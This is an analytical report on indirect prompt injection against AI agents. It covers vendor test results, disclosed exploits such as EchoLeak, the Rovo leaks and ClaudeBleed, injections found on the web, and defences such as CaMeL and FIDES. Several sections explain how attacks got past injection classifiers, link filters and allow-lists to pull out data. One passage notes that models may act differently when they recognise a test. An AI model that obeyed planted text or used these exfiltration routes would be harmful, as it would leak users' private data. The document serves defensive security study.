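In the computer-use test, where the agent operates a graphical interface, the attacker practised directly on the test scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, almost the same rate as in coding, but every success came from one of the 14 scenarios. That works out at about 15 successes in 200 attempts, or 7.5%, in that scenario.

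Anthropic repeated both tests with probes that scan tool results for signs of planted instructions. In coding, the probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to four. In computer use, the rate fell from 0.54% to 0.25% with thinking but rose from 0.39% to 0.43% without it. Anthropic attributes the rise to chance, since it amounts to one extra success in 2,800 attempts. The one vulnerable computer-use scenario remained so in every configuration.

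The probes also protected older models unevenly. They cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding and 28% in computer use. On Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, they barely changed the attack success rate in coding (0.45% to 0.41%), and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from eight to 11. That increase may be due to chance, but it still suggests that the probes did little to stop the attacks that worked on that model.

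### The browser tests

The claim that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browser agents comes from the browser test. Anthropic selected 129 simulated environments that it had kept out of training and in which the agent was certain to encounter the attack. Professional attackers supplied the planted content, and each scenario allowed ten attempts. Code in the environment checked whether the injection had worked.

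| Model, with thinking | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios that fell, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios that fell, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

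Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, combines the probes, which act on inputs, with a classifier that examines the agent's proposed tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. An attack has to fool the model and get past both the probes and the classifier.

The zero for Opus 5 is therefore a result for the whole system rather than the model alone. Mythos 5 is the clearest example, since it followed the attacker's instructions in almost a third of unprotected attempts and still scored zero in auto mode. The protected results alone do not distinguish the most vulnerable models from the least vulnerable.

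Anthropic does not separate the effect of the probes from that of the classifier in the browser test. In the coding tests, the probes reduced the attack success rate by at most 76%, for Opus 4.8 without thinking. If they had done equally well in the browser, the rate for Mythos 5 would have fallen from 29.7% to about 7%, leaving about 90 successful attacks for the classifier to stop. The settings differ, so this is only a rough illustration, but blocking outgoing actions probably accounted for much of the reduction.

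That gives some support to each side of the dispute over agent security. A control on the agent's actions seems to have stopped attacks that got past the model, as advocates of architectural limits would expect. But the control is itself a classifier trained to assess how dangerous each action looks, so an attacker might find an action that looks harmless to it. An allow-list would block an unlisted address regardless of the surrounding text. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because they act at different points. That difference makes independence more plausible, but an attack disguised as a routine step in the user's task could get past both.

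Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive but doesn't say whether the attackers revised their attacks with auto mode running. This matters because MELON and PIGuard also stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but adaptive attacks then succeeded in most of the scenarios. Auto mode may well be much stronger than either, but the published result of zero would be better evidence of that if the attackers had used their ten attempts to learn how to get past it.

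Many users will have protection between the two levels in the table, because Anthropic's Cowork product, in which it ran the tests, always uses the probes but doesn't always use auto mode. A company that leaves auto mode off cannot rely on the zero result, though it should do better than the 3.70% measured without protection. The results also omit how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked, so they don't show how much work the extra protection leaves unfinished.

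### What zero successes can rule out

A run of failed attacks limits how high the true success rate can plausibly be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

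Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios make 1,290 attempts, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.23%. Counting only the 129 scenarios raises the limit to 2.3%. An attacker whose planted text reached 10,000 agents could expect 23 successes at a rate of 0.23% and 230 at 2.3%.

The lower limit is justified only if ten attempts in one scenario are as informative as ten attempts spread across ten scenarios. The unprotected results show that they are less informative, because successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. If these had been distributed at random across the test, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 did. The attacker succeeded in more than four out of ten attempts in those 11 scenarios and failed every attempt in the other 118.

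The 2.3% limit avoids this problem by treating each scenario as one observation. Ten attempts of this kind would probably produce a successful attack in fewer than 2.3% of similar scenarios. Testing Opus 5 both with and without thinking doubles the number of failed attacks but adds no new scenarios, so it does little to lower the limit. To lower it to 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 different scenarios with no successful attacks.

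In auto mode, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none of 1,290 succeeded against Opus 5. This does not show that Opus 5 is safer in that mode, because two models with the same true rate of successful attacks could easily produce these results. The evidence that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 comes from the unprotected tests, where the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded dropped from 81 to 11.

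Both limits also assume that the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet. Anthropic instead chose them for quality and made sure the agent would see every attack. That guaranteed exposure makes the test harsher than ordinary browsing, where an agent may never open the page that carries the attack. But no calculation based on these 129 scenarios can cover types of attack they don't include.

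A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 32% of its audit conversations with Opus 5 and 43% of those with Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made. Those audits examine a model's general conduct, not its resistance to injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes behaviour. In an injection test, a simulated mailbox with an obvious trap could make the model more suspicious than a real one would, and adding more simulated mailboxes of the same kind would not correct for that.

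### Capability and robustness

The competition gave little evidence that more capable models are harder to deceive, though OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would. Across 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. With so few models, this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

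Within a single family, more capable models were sometimes more robust. Among the Claude 4.5 models, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku, the least capable, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. If a developer trains all its models similarly, the stronger ones may benefit more. But the next generation of Claude models doesn't follow this pattern. The table gives results with thinking and without safeguards. The benchmark column shows success within 15 attempts, and the other columns show the share of single attempts that succeeded.

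| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, where Sonnet 5 did worse. In browser tests without safeguards, however, Mythos 5 obeyed professional attackers about 30 times as often as Sonnet 5 did, so a company that chose a browser agent by the benchmark would have picked the more vulnerable model. Anthropic does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the browser attacks reached the models through screenshots and page contents, and training on text planted in emails or code files may not prepare a model for text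 inside a picture of a web page.

Letting a model reason before it acts doesn't have a consistent effect either. Thinking cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. For Sonnet 5, it cut the rate from 6.04% to 2.25% in computer use and made almost no difference in coding. Reasoning can help a model notice that an instruction came from a stranger, but it can also lead the model to justify following the instruction.

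These reversals are a reason not to sum up a model's security in one number. A model's results in browser use or coding are weak evidence of how secure it would be as the manager's mail assistant. In the competition, tool use, the category that includes email, was the most vulnerable of the three settings, with 4.82% of attempts succeeding, compared with 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. But attackers succeeded more often in computer use than in tool use against Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% compared with 8.9%) and Opus 4.5 (1.1% compared with 0.6%).

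## Leaks found in products and attacks seen in use

Tests of a model leave out much of the product a company installs, including the mailbox that feeds the model, the program that displays its answers, and the administrator's settings. Security researchers who attack finished products test all of these together. In 2025 and 2026 they found ways to get at private data through assistants from Microsoft, Atlassian and Anthropic. Gaps in ordinary software contributed to all six flaws in the table below. There is much less evidence about how criminals have used the technique.

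### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When a user asks a question, it looks up relevant emails and files that the user can open and adds them to the model's context window. Anyone who can email the user can therefore get text into that context window.

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, found that a single email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider. The attack worked when the user asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, and the user didn't have to click anything. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the data at risk included the chat history and anything Copilot had fetched from the user's files and messages.

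Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, used public reports to reconstruct how the attack got past three protections:

- A classifier scanned incoming text for planted instructions. The email read like an ordinary business request to a human, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed one of the formats for writing a link.
- The program that displays Copilot's answers loads images automatically, and an image's address can carry data to whoever runs the server. An allow-list blocked images from unapproved addresses. However, one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other sites, and the data left through that service.

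The classifier's failure is consistent with adaptive tests, in which attacks that resembled office messages were the hardest to flag. But the allow-list, an architectural limit, also failed. It checked the address correctly, but it included a service that should not have been approved because it forwarded requests elsewhere.

The two failures need different fixes. If Microsoft stops the Teams service from forwarding these requests, no email can use that route, however an attacker words it. Retraining the classifier on EchoLeak would catch similar emails, but an attacker could write a different one.

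Microsoft began repairing the flaw in the spring, deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June 2025. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

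Microsoft's changes are less clear. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside content, which is input sanitisation. They also mention reports of new options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, and Aim Labs says organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email. That setting removes the untrusted content altogether, but Copilot then can't summarise a client's message.

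Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences by whether each would stop the complete attack. The four that pass are an allow-list for links, a strict policy on what the browser may load, a controlled relay for images, and human approval. Marking outside text as untrusted and scanning outgoing data for secrets both fail. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so these ratings are weaker evidence for architectural limits than test results would be. They also rate a default of using only internal sources as a failure, which conflicts with their statement elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects.

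### Two leaks in Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an assistant for products from the software company Atlassian, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with a filter described earlier, found that a planted document could make Rovo leak data from both. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration in which a user uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo used its tool for opening web pages to send tickets and documents to an outside website without asking for approval. A user who reopened the chat later would see suggested ticket updates and no sign of the leak.

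The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening pages. An administrator could easily have believed that the setting prevented Rovo from sending data out.

PromptArmor says the attack would also work with text planted in a support ticket, so an attacker doesn't need to persuade an employee to upload a file. Companies invite strangers to write support tickets, so this route is open to outsiders, like the mail assistant's inbox.

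PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. According to The Hacker News (2026), PromptArmor followed up on 4 June and 29 July, and published after hearing nothing more. On 8 August, The Hacker News found no confirmation of a fix.

Another company, Varonis, found a separate flaw that it named RovoBlast. If a logged-in user clicked a crafted link, the link placed the attacker's instructions in the user's session. The attack could reach data in services connected to Rovo, such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Sources differ on how the data got out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* describes Rovo's browsing agent carrying data to the public web, while Rescana, a security firm, describes a leak through an image address. Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on its servers on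 8 July, but The Hacker News could not establish whether that fix also affected planted documents.

Images are a recurring channel for leaks. PromptArmor found that Rovo loads images in its answers, and it cites its earlier research on image-based leaks in five other products, including OpenAI's Codex and the Superhuman mail assistant.

### Attackers who pass for the user

RovoBlast delivered the attacker's text as if the user had typed it. Training a model to distrust tool outputs would not help in that case, because the surrounding software gave the text the user's authority before the model read it.

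Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had two similar flaws. The security company LayerX disclosed the first, ClaudeBleed, in May 2026. According to aicentral's *Open Sesame*, the extension accepted commands from any script running as part of Anthropic's website, including one inserted by another extension. LayerX showed that such an extension could make Claude share a Google Drive file with an outside address and then delete evidence of the access. Anthropic's patch added permission prompts for sensitive actions.

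In July, Manifold Security reported that Claude for Chrome started certain built-in tasks when it detected a click, without checking that a person had clicked. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI agent security* that another extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical for users who had let Claude act without asking permission, because Claude would then read the data silently.

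Both attacks work only if the victim has already installed a malicious extension, so they are harder to carry out than sending an email. Neither is strictly an indirect prompt injection, since the attacker doesn't have to plant text in something the agent reads. But they can expose the same data, and a model that resisted every planted instruction would still have been vulnerable to them.

Constantin groups Manifold's report with three others that appeared within about ten days in July. Adversa AI lists ChatGPT's connections to other services and the poisoning of agents' stored memories among the subjects.

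### Coding agents with too much access

A flaw disclosed on 22 July fits the usual pattern of indirect injection. It affected software that connects coding agents to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. An outsider could hide text in the description of a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, explains that an agent reviewing the request could then reach sensitive data with the developer's permissions. The data included confidential wiki pages, according to ThreatCluster's *Azure DevOps MCP Server Vulnerability Enables AI Agent Hijacking* (2026).

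The agent worked with the reviewer's credentials, so it could open those pages even though the person who wrote the pull request might not have been allowed to. David C's principle of lowering an agent's privileges to those of the text's author would have blocked the access, but it would also have stopped the agent from consulting an internal page that the reviewer needed for an honest review.

Microsoft researchers found a similar flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs a coding agent automatically when someone posts an issue or a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub. The computer running the agent holds secrets, such as the keys that programs use to log in to other services. Anthropic had removed these secrets from the environment of a tool that runs commands, but VPNCentral's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets* reports that a tool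 that reads files could still find them. In Microsoft's tests, the planted text also did not trigger Claude's safety filters, according to HEAL Security. Anthropic released a fix on 5 May 2026.

### What the vendors changed

The table compares the six flaws for which the most is known about the product's protections or the vendor's response. "Unclear" means that a detail has not been established.

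| Flaw | Private data within reach | Way in | Way out | Protections present | Vendor's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Chat history, emails, files | Email from a stranger | Image loaded through an approved Microsoft service | Injection classifier, link filter, allow-list | Fixed May 2025; reportedly strips some links and images, and offers options to exclude outside messages |
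| Planted document, Rovo | Jira tickets, Confluence documents, connected services | Uploaded file or other outside text | Tool that opens web pages | Switch that disables web search | None confirmed by 8 August 2026 |
| RovoBlast, Rovo | The same, including Slack and Microsoft 365 | Crafted link | Rovo's browsing agent or an image address | Unclear | Fixed 8 July 2026; kind of fix unclear |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | Keys and other secrets | GitHub issue, comment or pull request | Unclear | Secrets removed from one tool; model's safety filters | Fixed 5 May 2026; probably removed access |
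| ClaudeBleed, Claude for Chrome | Gmail, Google Drive | Script from another extension | Sharing a file with an outside address | Check on which website a script ran under | Permission prompts for sensitive actions, May 2026 |
| Forged click, Claude for Chrome | Gmail, Google Docs, Calendar | Click forged by another extension | Unclear | Silent reading only if the user allows Claude to act without asking | Unclear |

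Only one fix, the permission prompts for ClaudeBleed, clearly restricts what the agent can do. The Claude Code fix probably does too, since the flaw let one tool read secrets that Anthropic had kept from another. Microsoft's response to EchoLeak seems to combine a filter with an optional limit on what Copilot reads. The other three rows can't be classified. No vendor is known to have retrained a model in response to any of these flaws.

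Two further cases fit the same pattern of removing a capability, though the evidence for them is weaker. A course page, *EchoLeak and the Emergence of CVEs for AI*, mentions in passing that Microsoft fixed a leak called CamoLeak by turning off image rendering entirely. And aicentral reports that the AI company Perplexity disabled a feature of its Comet browser that had given system-level access to the user's computer without explicit permission.

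This count favours restrictions, but it may reflect how companies repair software more than which defence works best. An engineer can switch off a feature in a day, whereas retraining a model takes much longer and may break something else. Everyone can also see a new permission prompt, while a company can adjust a classifier or replace a model without announcing it. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, an advisory about another Copilot flaw that could disclose information, describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" and says customers need to take no action. Customers can't tell from this whether Microsoft closed a channel or trained a filter to recognise one more attack.

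Google, like OpenAI, does not expect a permanent fix for indirect prompt injection. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that the problem is not one "you 'solve' and move on".

### Demonstrations without a failure rate

One successful demonstration disproves the claim that no email can make an assistant leak data. It doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, because people who find leaks usually publish only the attempt that worked. Aim Labs may have tried three emails or three thousand before one got past Copilot's classifier. The Gray Swan competition could report a success rate only because its organisers also recorded failed attempts.

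The published cases are also a biased sample. Researchers who fail to break an assistant have little to publish, and journalists prefer leaks that need no click to those that need an unlikely series of mistakes. Six flaws in four products therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of assistants are vulnerable. They are more useful for learning where boundaries fail, though they may over-represent products that many researchers examine.

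Many of those who find these leaks also sell protection against them. On its EchoLeak page, Aim Labs recommends its own guardrail product as the remedy. CTech reports that Zenity, another security company, demonstrated attacks on several browser agents in the same week it announced $125 million in new funding. In one demonstration, a malicious email got Claude in Chrome to extract Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive. In another, a calendar invitation gave access to files on a Comet user's computer. A commercial motive is a better reason to doubt a company's claims about how widespread a problem is, or which product would prevent it, than to doubt that the attack works. Microsoft, for example, confirmed EchoLeak by fixing it.

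The cases are also a poor guide to the newest models. Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025, well before OpenAI began training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and a newer model might ignore the same email. Companies also often keep an older or cheaper model in a product after a better one appears. A newer model is less likely to fix the software flaws. A more capable model would not have noticed that another extension had forged a click, and it could still have opened web pages after an administrator switched off search.

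### Planted instructions on the public web

To look for real attackers, Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a web archive that adds two to three billion pages each month, and published the results in April 2026. Software first picked out pages containing phrases typical of prompt injections, but most were false alarms because many pages quoted injections to explain them. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by purpose, and people reviewed the results.

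Google found pranks that told AI agents to change their tone, requests to add helpful context to summaries, and attempts to make agents recommend a particular business. Some pages contained instructions meant to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Others contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine, but Google considered these unlikely to succeed.

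Few of the injections aimed to steal data, and those were less sophisticated than the rest. Google's published example was a website author's experiment. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used them on a large scale.

The number of malicious injections nevertheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The 32% figure also covers injections with any malicious purpose, not only data theft.

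Google's search of a public archive could not have found an attack like EchoLeak, because private emails never enter the archive. The search also left out most social media. Searching for familiar phrases finds crude attacks more easily than ones that read like normal text, so the low sophistication Google observed is partly a result of its method. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) also describes the prevalence and real-world impact of these attacks as unclear.

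The security company Forcepoint found ten live prompt injections on websites. The attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to log in to other services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that both Forcepoint and Google found harmless as well as malicious injections. A Forcepoint researcher said that the damage depends on the agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk.

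Some attacks aim to get money rather than data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found web pages with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The sums were small, such as $3. Rescana, the firm that also described the Rovo flaws, reports that the attacks worked on several models in controlled tests. They included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition. These models are well behind the best available in late 2026, and the tests aren't evidence that anyone's agent actually paid. Like the attacks on the vending machine, these attacks don't need the full lethal trifecta.

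### Criminal tools and confirmed thefts

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, based on posts in closed forums, reports that by the summer of 2026 criminal sellers were developing and advertising tools and services for indirect injection. Some posts discussed planting instructions in calendar invitations or combining them with malicious advertising. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reported that criminals were developing such tools to target AI agents.

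These advertisements suggest that sellers expect buyers, but they don't show that the tools work against a well-defended agent, and some may be scams. A tool that did work would weaken the argument that ordinary attackers lack the skill to get past filters, because a buyer would only need to choose a target.

None of these reports confirms that a criminal stole private data by planting instructions for a victim's agent. Microsoft said EchoLeak affected no customers, and Rescana found that neither PromptArmor nor Varonis had reported real attacks using the Rovo flaws.

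Attackers used AI agents as tools in two large incidents reported in September 2026. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, broke into 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data. Better resistance to injection in the victims' own assistants would not have prevented either incident.

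AI Agent Store (2026) describes a third case, a "live incident" documented by the security company Mitiga, in which files for a take-home programming exercise made a coding agent collect cloud credentials and send them out in under two minutes. The agent could run commands without approval. It is unclear whether this was a real theft or a demonstration, so it can't count as a confirmed theft.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Rovo's chat history showed no trace of the leak, and in EchoLeak the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. A company that investigated a leaked contract might find only valid actions by an employee's own account. To trace the leak to an injection, the company would need records of what the agent had read and every request it had sent.

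## Experiments on separating reading from acting

In an ordinary agent, the same model reads outside text and chooses the next action. Several research groups have built agents in which the model that chooses actions never reads outside text, or sees only a few values extracted from it. A planted instruction may still mislead the model that reads it, but that model cannot send anything. These designs stop many attacks, however they are worded. Most also complete fewer tasks than ordinary agents, and an attacker can often still alter the information the agent works with.

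### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request, makes a plan and calls tools. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose the manager asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email, store it as the variable VAR1, and get a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to display VAR2. Because the privileged model receives only the names of the variables, an instruction in the email cannot reach it.

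The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's answer directly only if software can check that the answer is harmless, for example by confirming that it is one of a fixed list of categories. For free text, the privileged model receives only a variable name, because an injection could make the quarantined model write a new injection into its answer.

Willison did not test the proposal, which he called "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. It also fails if the manager pastes a stranger's text into the request. The displayed summary could contain a link or an image that sends data out, so Willison would allow only approved addresses for both.

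### CaMeL and a document for Bob

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw in the Dual LLM pattern and built a system called CaMeL to correct it. Willison (2025) explains the flaw with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker can write in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then follow its original plan and send the document there without seeing the address.

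CaMeL deals with the request in four steps. First, the privileged model, which sees only what the user typed, writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of the Python language. A simplified plan might be:

```
notes    = get_latest_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
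send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Second, ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program line by line. At each `ask_reader` line, the interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which must return a value in a set format, such as an email address.

Third, the interpreter labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Values derived from the notes inherit the notes' labels, so the address remains untrusted even if it looks normal. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gets the same result for an address taken from an email, using a formal model of CaMeL.

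Fourth, before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy, which is a short function that takes the proposed tool call and the labels on its inputs and returns "allow" or "deny". An email policy might require the recipient to be on a trusted list and have permission to read the attachment. If the address is unknown, the assistant can ask the user to approve the message.

With that policy, an attacker who can write in the notes could try several things:

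| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a step, such as forwarding the mailbox | Fails, because the plan already exists and the model reading the notes has no tools |
| Replace Bob's address | The policy refuses the new address or asks the user |
| Replace the document's name with that of a more sensitive file | The plan fetches the wrong file. The policy stops the email if Bob may not read that file, and otherwise Bob receives it |
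| Falsify facts in the notes that the user later asks about | Succeeds, because a false answer breaks no rule about where data may go |

The policy treats Bob's real address the same way, since it also comes from the notes. If Bob isn't on the trusted list, the user has to approve the email even when there is no attack.

### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of DeepMind's own AgentDojo tests, no attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens.

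The loss is much larger with a weaker model. When Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 30.7% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 63.5% to 30.0%. Writing a correct program before seeing any data is probably harder for a small model than choosing one action at a time. Across five models, *AutoDojo* found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but on four of the models it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters, because it may have to rewrite a faulty program and call the quarantined model several times.

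*AutoDojo* also cites a study in which CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, the benchmark where agents must change their plans in response to what they read. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because including it would have required writing extensive policies for each application.

### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES doesn't need a complete plan at the start. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent, and software tracks what each choice depends on. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every value two labels. The first is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that depends on untrusted data is untrusted. The second is the set of people who may read the value. When the agent combines two values, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read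 the contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the price list, an email that draws on both may go only to

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if it depends only on trusted data, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. A company might loosen the first rule by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but letting the body draw on a web page.

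If the planner read a stranger's email directly, everything it decided afterwards would be untrusted, and the first rule would block most further actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does, but shows the planner anything that wouldn't change the planner's label. The planner can also send a question about a variable to a quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner see it.

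Suppose the manager asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner uses the quarantined model to check whether the emails contain a request. If the answer is yes, the planner has the details extracted into a variable and passes it to the calendar. A stranger's email could add a false meeting to the calendar, but it could not make the planner send the contract.

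Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged equally across the four applications, the rate fell from 84% to 50%. Hiding text in variables recovered some of the tasks that the rules alone blocked, and using a stronger model recovered more. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

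The researchers counted 152 successful attacks on the undefended agent and none on FIDES with its rules. AgentDojo's checks had recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after reviewing them by hand. A larger limitation is that Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. The result therefore shows that the software enforces its rules, but not that a company would put the labels in the right places. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

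### Six design patterns

The rule that untrusted input must not trigger consequential actions comes from Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees, so they describe ways to build agents with more limited abilities.

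| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests nobody anticipated, and any use of what the action finds | Planted text in the results has no effect on the model |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Changing the plan in response to what it reads | Alter the inputs to planned calls, such as the body of an email |
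| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Letting the planner see what the text says | Alter the values in the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps it can't write in advance | Alter text that passes through the program |
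| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on how the user phrased the request | Influence which query runs, but not how the model presents the result |

Context minimisation is mainly for chatbots whose own users may be malicious. The rest protect a user from third parties.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten imagined applications, including an email and calendar assistant, but did not measure attack rates or completed tasks. They argue that the assistant would lose little usefulness by planning first, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what an email contains. The FIDES study supports this, finding that only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which involve email and calendars, required the planner to choose its actions after reading the data. In banking and Slack, about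 43% did, often because the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file.

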